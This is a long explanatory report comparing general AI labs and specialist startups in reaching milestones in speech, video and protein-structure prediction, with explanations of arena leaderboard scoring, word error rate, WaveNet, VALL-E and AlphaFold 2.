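# Who reaches new AI milestones first: general labs or specialist startups

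## What counts as getting there first

AI systems now produce text, speech, music, images, video, protein structures and robot movements. Each of these is a modality, a kind of input or output that a model handles. The first to reach each one was sometimes a large company that builds general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Google, and sometimes a startup that worked only on that modality.

Whether general labs or specialist startups tend to get there first matters for safety, because the people who oversee AI watch only a few companies closely. Government testing institutes put most of their effort into the largest general-purpose models. Some laws take effect only when the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model reaches a set level, called a compute threshold, and a small model that does one job very well can stay far below it. If convincing voice cloning, for example,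 appears first in a big lab, testers have a fair chance of seeing it before the public does, but if it appears first in a startup, they will probably find out along with everyone else. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, a review of 2025 by a company that benchmarks AI models, found that small labs were still competing with large ones in image and video generation, but no longer in language models.

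### Who the contenders are

A general lab is a company whose main work is general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google (with its research arm Google DeepMind), Anthropic, Meta, xAI, ByteDance and Alibaba. A specialist startup is an independent company that exists to build AI for one medium or domain, such as ElevenLabs for speech, Suno for music, Runway for video and Physical Intelligence for robots. A platform company already has a large media or internet business and builds its own models alongside it. The main example is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that makes the video generator Kling. Universities, the fourth source, seldom sell anything, but they publish methods, and sometimes working models, that companies adopt.

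Some companies could fit more than one category. ByteDance owns TikTok and Alibaba runs online shops, so either could be classed as a platform company. They count as general labs here because both also build general-purpose language models, while Kuaishou is known in AI mainly for Kling. Artificial Analysis divides the labs in its video charts into only two groups, broad-focus and media-focused, and puts Kuaishou in the second, with startups such as Runway and Pika. In the same review, Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language, speech and video models, with the broad labs for video and with the specialists for speech. By its main work, MiniMax is a general lab. Some developers don't fit well in any category. 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, discusses how a film company, Utopai, came to own the video model that ranked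 second in the world in late September.

The kind of company is also separate from the kind of model. A narrow model covers one domain, whoever builds it, while a general model handles many and usually has a language model at its core. General labs often build narrow models, such as Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance, which both make video. So a general lab can reach a milestone first without a general model doing so. If a general lab gets there first, overseers are at least watching the right company, but rules for general-purpose models may not cover what it built.

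Four well-known systems are hard to classify as the work of either a general lab or a specialist startup. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works only in biology but came from DeepMind, a general lab. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, grew out of university research in Germany. One startup, Runway, contributed to it, and another, Stability AI, paid for the computing. Kling looks like a specialist's product, but its owner had an enormous video app before it had a video model. Udio is a music startup, but its founders came from Google DeepMind, so some of its know-how began in a general lab.

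### Four meanings of "first"

A first demonstration is the first published system to show an ability, whether or not outsiders could use it. First public use means the first system of useful quality that outsiders could run or buy, including open weights, which are model files that anyone can download. A first independent lead is first place on a measure that the developer does not run, such as a blind vote or a blind contest. The remaining test is who leads in late 2026.

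The first demonstration, the first public use and the standings in late 2026 matter for different reasons. Overseers learn from a demonstration that an ability exists and that others will soon try to copy it. Strangers can start misusing the ability once it is in public use. The standings in late 2026 show whether an early lead lasted or gave way to absorption, in which general models come to match or beat the specialists in their own field.

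The lead must be independent because developers grade their own models generously. When xAI launched its video generator Grok Imagine 1.0 in early 2026, human raters in the company's own video editing comparison preferred its model to Runway's Aleph 64.1 percent of the time. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the launch, reports that figure alongside first-place rankings on a leaderboard that xAI does not run, and only those rankings count as an independent lead.

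A model can also meet these tests in an unexpected order. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Alibaba's video model HappyHorse-1.0 reached first place on independent leaderboards in April 2026 while still in a closed beta test, before the public could use it.

### How blind votes become a score

In speech, music, images and video, the usual independent measure is an arena, a website that ranks models by people's blind choices between two outputs. The best known is Arena (formerly LMArena), and Artificial Analysis runs another. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, the image arena that Artificial Analysis opened in 2024 picks two models at random, gives both the same prompt and shows the two pictures to a visitor, who chooses the one that better reflects the prompt.

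Turning thousands of such choices into a ranking takes a little mathematics. Suppose each model has a hidden strength, and that model A beats model B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Write each strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the model's rating, and the probability that voters prefer A becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

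which is the Elo formula, familiar from chess. A computer then looks for the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes.

On the June 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had a score of 1,211 and Google's Veo 3.1 had 1,094. The difference Rb − Ra is −117, so E = 1/(1 + 10^(−117/400)), or about 0.66. Voters should therefore prefer Seedance, the joint leader, about 66 percent of the time and Veo, in fourth place, about one time in three. A 10-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 51 percent, too small an advantage to notice in use, while a 400-point gap gives it 91 percent.

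A model's overall win rate can be much higher than its win rate against a close rival. When Midjourney v6 led the image arena in 2024, it had won 71 percent of its matches against the whole field, including weak models. Its 20-point lead over Stable Diffusion 3 implied that voters would prefer it to that model only about 53 percent of the time.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing. Someone has to choose a reference point for the scale, and that choice can change. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* fixes Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,000. In June the same model had 1,093. A score of 1,150 in November is therefore a better result than 1,150 in June, and it is a mistake to compare raw scores across the two dates or between two websites.

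The method of turning votes into ratings also affects the rankings. The Elo system used in chess updates ratings after each game, and the result depends on how far one game can move a player's rating. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, while the Bradley–Terry method has no such settings to adjust. Both big arenas now use Bradley–Terry. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's account of its published code, also describes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

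### Margins of error and ties

Every rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so arenas publish a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true score about 95 times in 100 if the voting were repeated many times. In the June example, both scores had a margin of about 9 points. Taking the extremes of both ranges, Seedance 2.0 could lead Veo 3.1 by as little as 99 points or as much as 135, so the 66 percent might really be 64 or 69, but the lead is clear either way. HappyHorse-1.0 also scored 1,211, however, and the board gave both it and Seedance a possible rank of first or second. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* from November, two versions of one model ranked third and fourth with scores of 939 and 938, but each score had a margin of 14 points, so the one-point gap is too small to show which is better.

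Early scores are the least reliable. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's front-end coding board with 1,838 points, 23 ahead of the next model, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of Arena's rankings, called the lead clear. The model had 1,215 votes and a margin of error of 21 points. Two weeks later it had 2,159 votes and its lead had shrunk to 2 points, which IT之家 rightly treated as a tie. Jason Mars, one of the Michigan researchers, made the same point about chess: "You need many, many games to know what the truth is."

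Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent, and it acknowledges that this makes its published margins slightly too narrow if votes from the same person or on the same prompt tend to go the same way. A sensible rule is to credit an independent lead only where the gap is larger than the margins, and to call the rest ties.

A certain lead can also be small. On 12 May 2026, Arena (2026) ranked ByteDance first in text-to-video with 1,457 points and Alibaba second with 1,435, each plus or minus 9. The ranges do not overlap, so ByteDance was ahead, but by the rating formula voters would still have chosen Alibaba's clip 47 times out of 100.

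### Why two arenas can have different leaders

Leaderboards can disagree about who is first simply because they rank different models. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) had Google in first place on 12 December 2025, with OpenAI close enough that the order was uncertain, but it listed no Runway models. Artificial Analysis ranked Runway's Gen-4.5 first at the end of that year. Whether a general lab or a specialist startup led video that month therefore depended on the leaderboard. Some rankings exclude models on purpose. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, shows foreign models only for reference. On its October 2026 list for turning images into video, as reported in 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), Alibaba's Wan 3.0 is second with 66.63 points, although a Google model scored 67.38.

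The leaderboards also differ in who votes. Arena's video board took votes from people on a Discord server. Artificial Analysis relied on user votes in June 2026, but by December it counted only votes from screened evaluators, who worked through a fixed set of 1,000 prompts for video with sound. These evaluators cannot vote until each clip has played for at least 8 seconds. About one matchup in five is a check with a known consensus answer, and evaluators who fail the checks lose all their votes from that session. This probably gives cleaner data, but from a narrower group of people judging a narrower set of requests.

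Which video model comes first can also depend on whether the clips have sound. Artificial Analysis ranks silent video and video with sound separately. In June, HappyHorse and Seedance tied on video with sound, but HappyHorse led by 84 points on silent video, which corresponds to viewers preferring its clips about 62 percent of the time.

Ranks can also make disagreements between leaderboards look larger than the scores do. Grok Imagine ranked first in text-to-video at Artificial Analysis when it launched and fourth on Arena. On Arena it was 9 points behind the Google model ahead of it, which means it would be expected to win about 49 of every 100 votes between the two.

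"Independent" also needs a small qualification. Artificial Analysis accepts no payment for listings or favourable results, but it sells benchmarking services to the industry and says its work with leading labs informs which capabilities it tests. Its evaluations are more independent than a developer's tests of its own model, but the labs still have some influence over what counts as a good video.

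### What a vote leaves out

Leaderboard scores leave out price. On the June board, xAI's video model and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro were in a statistical tie, at 1,078 and 1,072, but a minute of video cost $4.20 from xAI and $30 from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* reports quality, price and waiting time separately. Price and waiting time may matter more than quality to a buyer who expects to try a prompt twenty times before getting a usable clip. A model can also score well before outside developers have access to it. For HappyHorse, one of the joint leaders, the June board listed "Coming soon" in place of a price for outside developers.

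A vote is also a poor measure of control, meaning how far a user can steer the result. An evaluator compares two finished clips of about ten seconds, but a film editor needs the same face in shot after shot, or one object changed and everything else left alone. Artificial Analysis runs separate leaderboards for editing. Professional users' needs also differ. Artificial Analysis notes in its methodology that one model may lead on lip movements and another on animation or on-screen text, so a studio making a brand film and a team making a product demo could reasonably choose different models. A single overall score hides these differences.

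A blind vote always produces a winner, even when both outputs fail, so the top-ranked model may still be unable to do the task. *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reports that when journalists at The Markup asked the leading video tools for particular dances, none of the videos showed the requested dance. An arena would still have recorded a preference between any two of those clips and adjusted the ratings.

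Rankings barely account for safety, and when they do, it can lower a developer's score. Grok Imagine reached the top of a ranking shortly after users of the social network X had exploited Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, which led to investigations and bans in several countries. Preference votes don't measure such harms. SuperCLUE gives a model zero for any prompt that the model's restrictions block, including limits on showing real people, and this lowered the totals of Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. On its video-editing boards, Artificial Analysis rates a model only on the prompts it completed and notes the refusals, so they don't lower its score.

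## Speech, 2014 to 2026

Speech is the earliest of the six fields. It includes recognition, which turns a recording into text, and synthesis, which turns text into a voice. Large companies set nearly every record in recognition and did most of the landmark research in synthesis, but a startup, ElevenLabs, first gave the public an easy way to copy a voice well. Spoken conversation with a machine needs both recognition and synthesis, and general models have dominated it since 2024, though a specialist now leads one ranking.

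The label "general lab" fits the early years loosely, because no company in 2014 made general-purpose models as its main business. Baidu (the Chinese search company), Microsoft and IBM were the forerunners of today's general labs, since their research groups worked on many kinds of AI and none of the three companies depended on speech.

### Scoring a transcript

Researchers grade recognition by word error rate, or WER. They line up the software's output with a reference transcript that people have checked, and count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives the formula:

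WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the reference

If someone says "please call me back on Tuesday" and the software writes "please tall me back Tuesday morning", it has swapped one word, dropped one and added one, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50 percent. Because added words count as errors, a bad enough transcript can score above 100 percent. All words have equal weight, so dropping an "um" counts as much as dropping a "not".

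### Recognition: Baidu, Microsoft and the argument over human parity

Older speech recognisers were chains of hand-tuned parts. One matched sounds to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), a pronouncing dictionary matched phonemes to words, and other parts dealt with noise and accents. In *Deep Speech* (2014), Hannun, Case and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab replaced most of that chain with a single neural network.

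The network takes in a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. For each moment it outputs a probability for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so a stream such as c, c, blank, a, t, t becomes "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the streams that reduce to the right transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter falls in the recording. Baidu took this technique from academic researchers. A separate language model, trained on 220 million phrases, then corrected phonetic spellings such as "bostin".

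Baidu also collected its own data, recording 5,000 hours of read speech from 9,600 people. It mixed in noise from public videos and played loud noise into some speakers' headphones so that they would raise their voices as people do in a crowd. The system got 16.0 percent of words wrong on a standard test of telephone calls, then the best published result on the full test. On noisy recordings it got 19.1 percent wrong, compared with 30.5 percent for the best commercial system, but Baidu had built that test itself.

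Two years later, Microsoft announced that a machine had matched people at transcribing conversation. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used the same telephone test, which has two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4 percent, but that figure traced back to a "personal communication", so the team measured the rate itself. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week it included the test recordings without saying so. In the paper's revised version, of February 2017, the company's transcribers got 5.9 percent of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome. Microsoft's system, which combined the outputs of many neural networks, got 5.8 percent and 11.0 percent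 wrong.

IBM disputed the human figures within months. Its researchers had the recordings transcribed more carefully, and their best transcriber had a word error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and only 6.8 percent on CallHome. By those figures, Microsoft's system was slightly behind people on Switchboard, the easier half of the test, and made about 60 percent more errors than they did on CallHome, the harder half. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM's team called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They also pointed out that the training recordings included 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

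Microsoft's researchers acknowledged in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that the measurement of human performance was "somewhat murky". *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) lists professional error rates of 5.1 to 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 to 11.3 percent on CallHome, depending on how much care the transcribers took. The fairest reading is that Microsoft matched ordinary commercial transcription in 2016 but not careful transcription.

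The Switchboard benchmark was also nearing the end of its usefulness. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) puts the best published word error rate at 4.3 percent. It lowers that record to 2.3 percent by correcting mistakes in the official transcripts, some of which had been counted as machine errors, and by changing the scoring rules.

### Whisper and open release

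These systems did well on the kinds of recording they had trained on and worse elsewhere. To try to fix this, OpenAI trained Whisper, released in September 2022, on a more varied set of 680,000 hours of audio from internet sites it did not name. It used the transcripts that came with the audio and filtered out the worst automatically instead of checking them by hand. About 65 percent of the data was English. Another 18 percent paired foreign speech with English translations, and the rest covered 98 other languages with transcripts in the same language.

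Models specialised for LibriSpeech, a test made from audiobook recordings, still beat Whisper on that test, but Whisper made about half as many errors as they did across many different kinds of recording. OpenAI published the code and model files under a licence that allows commercial use, so a startup that wanted transcription no longer had to train its own system. A general lab was therefore first to release an open speech recogniser of broadly useful quality, and it did so with a narrow model.

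Other companies still sell access to Whisper Large v3. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists several hosts in November 2026, with error rates between 4.1 and 10.1 percent. They all run versions of the same model, so the differences probably come from how each host splits long recordings and sets the software's options.

### Synthesis: one sample at a time

Before 2016, the most natural-sounding synthesisers joined fragments of one person's recorded speech. DeepMind's WaveNet, which appeared in September 2016, generated the sound wave directly.

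Digital audio is a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second in WaveNet's case. WaveNet first rounds each number to one of 256 levels, with finer steps for quiet sounds. Its network then looks at the numbers so far and outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible next values. The software draws one value at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the list and repeats the process 16,000 times for every second of speech. In symbols, the probability of a whole recording x is the product of these steps:

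p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The patterns in a speech wave span many thousands of samples, and processing each sample separately would be too slow. WaveNet therefore stacks layers that skip samples. The lowest layer combines neighbouring samples, the next combines points two samples apart, then four, then eight. Ten such layers cover 1,024 samples, and several stacks in a row cover more. Without further guidance the network produces fluent babble, so DeepMind also gave it the sounds and pitch that matched the text.

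On a scale of 1 to 5, listeners gave WaveNet's American English speech an average of 4.21, about halfway between Google's best earlier system (3.86) and real recordings (4.55). WaveNet was far too slow to sell, producing only 0.02 seconds of sound per second of computing, but a year later a version about 1,000 times faster was running in Google Assistant. Google was thus the first both to demonstrate neural speech of this quality and to release it to the public.

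Google's Tacotron 2, from December 2017, removed most of the hand-built language analysis. One network turned letters into a spectrogram, and a modified WaveNet turned the spectrogram into sound. After the system was trained on 24.6 hours of one professional speaker, listeners rated its speech 4.53 and the recordings 4.58. When they heard both versions of a sentence side by side, they preferred the recording by a small but statistically significant margin. Synthesis of single sentences in one voice was therefore almost solved five years before ElevenLabs had a product.

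### Copying a voice from three seconds

Tacotron 2 needed a day's worth of studio recordings for each voice. Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, needed three seconds of audio, even for speakers who were not in its training data.

VALL-E first compresses speech with EnCodec, an audio compressor from Meta that splits each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This reduces 24,000 audio samples a second to 600 codes, few enough for the kind of model that generates text. VALL-E receives the phonemes of the new sentence and the codes of a three-second recording of the speaker. One network predicts the first code of each frame in order, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because the sequence opens with a particular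 person talking, the most likely continuation is the same voice, often with the same emotion and room echo. A second network fills in the other seven codes, and EnCodec turns them all back into sound.

Microsoft trained VALL-E on about 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. It published samples and a paper but not the model or its code, and warned that people could use VALL-E to impersonate others or fool voice-identification systems.

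### What ElevenLabs released

ElevenLabs opened a public test of its first model, Eleven v1, in the same month. Anyone could type text and hear it read with plausible intonation, without marking it up by hand. Anyone could also clone a voice. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, a free tool made an instant copy from a 30-second sample, and heavier use required a monthly fee. Multilingual v2 followed in August 2023 and could speak nearly 30 languages.

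Voice cloning existed before ElevenLabs. Lyrebird, a Montreal startup, showed a tool in 2017 that copied a voice from one minute of audio, and a lone developer, James Betker, released Tortoise, an open but slow model, in 2022. ElevenLabs' advance was to combine good quality, speed, short voice samples and an ordinary website. The company has not published how its models work, so it is hard to tell how much of this was new science.

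In a company post, ElevenLabs (2026) calls Eleven v1 the first model "to cross the uncanny valley of speech". Independent evidence supports a smaller lead. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* of August 2026, where people vote blind on the companies' own stock voices, Multilingual v2 has 1,097 points. Google's Studio voices, from February 2023, have 1,070 and its WaveNet voices 902. Listeners would therefore pick ElevenLabs over WaveNet about 75 percent of the time, but over the Studio voices only about 54 percent. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, released three months after Multilingual v2, has about the same score, 1,102. The votes don't cover voice cloning, which set ElevenLabs apart.

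Google and Microsoft had already released speech synthesis as stock voices for software developers, but they held back voice cloning. From 2021, Microsoft sold custom voices only to customers who applied and showed the speaker's recorded consent. Meta withheld its Voicebox model in June 2023 because of the risk of misuse, and OpenAI kept its own cloning system, Voice Engine, from general release. Concern about misuse was reasonable, since people began abusing ElevenLabs' tool within weeks of its launch. Commercial incentives probably mattered as well, because voice was ElevenLabs' whole business but only one of hundreds of features at Google.

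### Conversation moves inside general models

Voice assistants used to chain three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply and a synthesiser read it aloud. Transcription lost the user's tone of voice, and each model added delay. OpenAI's earlier voice mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to answer with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which handled text, images and sound in a single network and answered in about a third of a second. Its new voice mode did not reach all paying users until September. Kyutai, a nonprofit lab in Paris, had already put a model called Moshi online in July for anyone to talk to. Moshi was full-duplex, meaning it could process the user's speech while producing its own. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's turn-by-turn voice system with a full-duplex model, GPT-Live, in July 2026. The old system had 150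 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026).

Moshi was early, but it did poorly on hard reasoning questions. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes a test that Artificial Analysis made by converting such questions from text to audio. Moshi answered 4.4 percent correctly, and an audio version of GPT-4o answered 54.3 percent correctly. Nine models now score above 98 percent, so the test barely distinguishes the leading models any more.

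Longer reasoning delays a speech model's replies, which is a defect in conversation. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, from May 2026, scored 96.6 percent on the test when set to reason at length and 71.8 percent when set to reason as little as possible. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives the delays as 2.33 and 1.12 seconds respectively, while natural conversation needs less than half a second.

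### Who leads in late 2026

Artificial Analysis ranks all three skills, with two rankings for conversation.

| Skill | Date | First place | Score | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 24 November | Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% WER | General lab | Narrow |
| Reading text aloud | 18 November | ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 | 1,341 Elo | Specialist startup | Narrow |
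| Conversation, overall index | Early December | Phonic 1.1 | 90.1 | Specialist startup | Speech only, but with broad knowledge |
| Conversation, blind preference | Early December | Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1,078 Elo | General lab | General |

In transcription, ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 follows Alibaba at 1.9 percent and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 at 2.0, differences of two or three words in a thousand. The best general model on the list, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gets 2.8 percent of words wrong and ranks behind fourteen transcription models. It also costs $18.15 per 1,000 minutes of audio, against $2.82 for Alibaba's. The list doesn't include the newer Gemini 4, so the gap may be smaller. According to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark*, a Gemini model came second in an earlier version of the ranking without any specific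 training for transcription.

Narrow transcription systems have also used general models. By November 2025, the most accurate English systems on Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) combined a network that processes sound with a language model that writes the words. One of them, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, uses a language model from Alibaba.

In speech synthesis, the lead has changed hands often. In November 2025, Modular (2025), whose software ran the model, announced that a system from the startup Inworld had reached first place. Alibaba passed Google and Inworld on 3 June 2026 with 1,219 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). Over the summer, Alibaba's next model and Simba 3.2, from the startup Speechify, swapped first place. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* reported Alibaba ahead by 1,236 to 1,234, and on 2 August Simba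 led by 1,229 to 1,227. The margins of error were 16 points, so a two-point lead was a tie. Later, the startup Cartesia announced that its Sonic-3.6 was first, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia*.

ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 on 28 September. In the company's announcement, *Eleven v4*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) wrote that the model had a new architecture, spoke more than 90 languages and won about 75 percent of the blind comparisons that ElevenLabs cited. Its first place in an independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, is better evidence, and it still held that place seven weeks later. General models have not matched the specialists at reading text aloud. GPT-Realtime-2 had 1,062 points on the August board, so listeners would have preferred Simba 3.2 about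 72 percent of the time. GPT-Realtime-2 also cost 19 times as much per character as Simba 3.2.

In live conversation, general labs took turns in the lead until a startup passed them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its index on 23 June, GPT-Realtime-2 was first with 77.2. On 15 September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking took the lead with 82.6, ahead of an OpenAI model at 81.5 (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). A month later, xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 passed them both, Riley (2026) reported for the technology news site SiliconANGLE. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* showed Phonic, a startup that makes voice models, in first place with 90.1, followed by Grok with 85.5 and Google's new Gemini 4 Live with 84.7.

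Phonic's lead depends partly on what the index includes. In June the index averaged tests of reasoning, of turn-taking and interruptions, and of completing tasks with software tools. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* now replaces the turn-taking test with blind preference and the share of live tasks completed. Phonic 1.1 has no turn-taking score, so it could not have appeared in the June version. It does lead on tool use, completing 82.8 percent of tasks to Gemini 4 Live's 75.0 percent.

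In the blind vote, Phonic has 1,051 points, 27 behind the leading model, which is Google's. When Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* had similar numbers of votes in September, its margins of error were about 27 or 30 points, so the top few models are probably tied. Preference is also a weak guide to usefulness here. When the arena launched in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live first on preference, although it completed only 74.6 percent of its tasks. A Grok model completed 94.7 percent, but the two models' preference scores imply that listeners would have chosen Google's about 69 percent of the time.

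Artificial Analysis found at the end of 2025 that the vast majority of voice agents still used the older chain. Startups often use a general lab's model for the middle step. In July 2026 the standard agents from ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Inworld all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide what to say, and Deepgram's used OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. ElevenLabs has since added a speech-to-speech model, Eleven Realtime v1 Max, which scores 80.1 on the December index.

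## Protein structure, 2018 to 2026

The first milestone in protein structure prediction is easier to date than human parity in speech, which researchers argued over for years. Protein researchers had set up a blind contest long before any AI company entered. DeepMind, a general lab, reached the milestone in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a narrow model. University groups, startups and other large companies then copied and extended the method, and in 2026 general models began to design proteins too.

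### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap, but measuring the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. By 2020 laboratories had measured about 170,000 structures but read hundreds of millions of sequences. Researchers try to close that gap with structure prediction, which means computing the shape from the sequence.

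Researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Laboratories tell the organisers which structures they are about to finish, the organisers publish only the sequences, and entrants submit predictions before anyone outside those laboratories knows the structures. In the 2024 round, according to CASP (2026), more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 models of more than 150 targets.

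Independent assessors score the CASP entries and may not compete in the categories they judge. The contest has ties to Google DeepMind, one of its most famous entrants. John Jumper, AlphaFold's lead researcher, sits on its advisory board. According to a summary on the Rosetta@home forum, CASP co-founder John Moult told the health news site STAT in 2025 that DeepMind would pay for about a year of the contest's work. A sponsor has little room to influence the result because nobody can look up the answers in advance.

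CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Software lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can and counts the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

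A predicted structure has a GDT_TS score of 82.5 if 60 percent of the chain is within 1 Å of its experimentally determined position, 80 percent within 2 Å, 90 percent within 4 Å and all of it within 8 Å. According to a rough guide the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi gave in 2018, a random guess scores about 20, a prediction with the right general layout about 50, and one with nearly every detail in place more than 90.

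### AlphaFold's two wins

DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. The original AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain to fit those distances. The hardest category had 43 protein segments with no known structure similar enough to copy. AlphaFold predicted 24 of these to high accuracy, and the next-best method predicted 14. DeepMind defined high accuracy as at least 0.7 on the TM-score, which measures how well two whole shapes match on a scale from 0 to 1.

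DeepMind clearly won the 2018 round of CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, but many of its predictions were still too rough for a biologist to rely on. In 2020 its rebuilt system, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 GDT over all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second overall. In their 2021 paper in *Nature*, Jumper and colleagues put AlphaFold 2's typical error along the backbone (the chain without its side groups) at 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next-best method. An error of 1 Å is close to the difference between two laboratory measurements of the same protein.

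### How AlphaFold 2 works

The system first searches databases for related proteins in other species. It then lines up their sequences so that matching positions share a column, producing a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment contains indirect evidence about shape. Suppose positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, so species that have it often have a second mutation that reverses the other. If two columns tend to change together, those positions are probably close in space.

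AlphaFold 2 keeps its intermediate results in two tables. The first has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein chain. The second has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 for a chain of 300 amino acids, and each entry holds evidence about where the two positions sit relative to each other.

A stack of 48 neural network blocks, the Evoformer, then refines both tables and passes information between them. Columns that vary together change the entry for that pair, and the pair table in turn affects which positions the network compares in the alignment. The Evoformer also makes use of simple geometry. For any three positions i, j and k, the distances must satisfy

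d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k)

so if position 20 is near 85, and 85 is near 140, then 20 cannot be far from 140. The network does not enforce this rule exactly. It updates each pair by looking at the other two sides of every triangle that the pair belongs to, and during training it learns to make them agree.

The last part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle of three backbone atoms that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point. Over eight rounds, the network shifts and rotates each one into place and sets the angles of the side groups. The result goes back through the whole network three more times. AlphaFold 2 also estimates its error at each position, so a biologist can see which parts of the structure to trust.

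DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, and on about 350,000 of its own confident predictions for other sequences. The system cannot chat, write code or predict a protein's shape from a description in words. DeepMind put its engineers and computing power into a design for this one problem instead of making a general model larger, and that design depended on decades of public data from biologists.

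### RoseTTAFold and ESMFold

DeepMind only outlined its method at the 2020 contest and did not publish the code until July 2021. In the meantime, Baker's laboratory started work on its own version. Its network, RoseTTAFold, processes the sequence, the table of pairs and the three-dimensional coordinates in parallel, passing information among them throughout. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The laboratory opened a public server in June 2021, a few weeks before DeepMind released its code, so a university was first in public use although a general lab had given the first demonstration.

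DeepMind soon had far more users. It worked with a European bioinformatics institute to publish predicted structures in a free database, which covered more than 200 million proteins by 2022. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, said in February 2026 that more than 3 million researchers had used the database.

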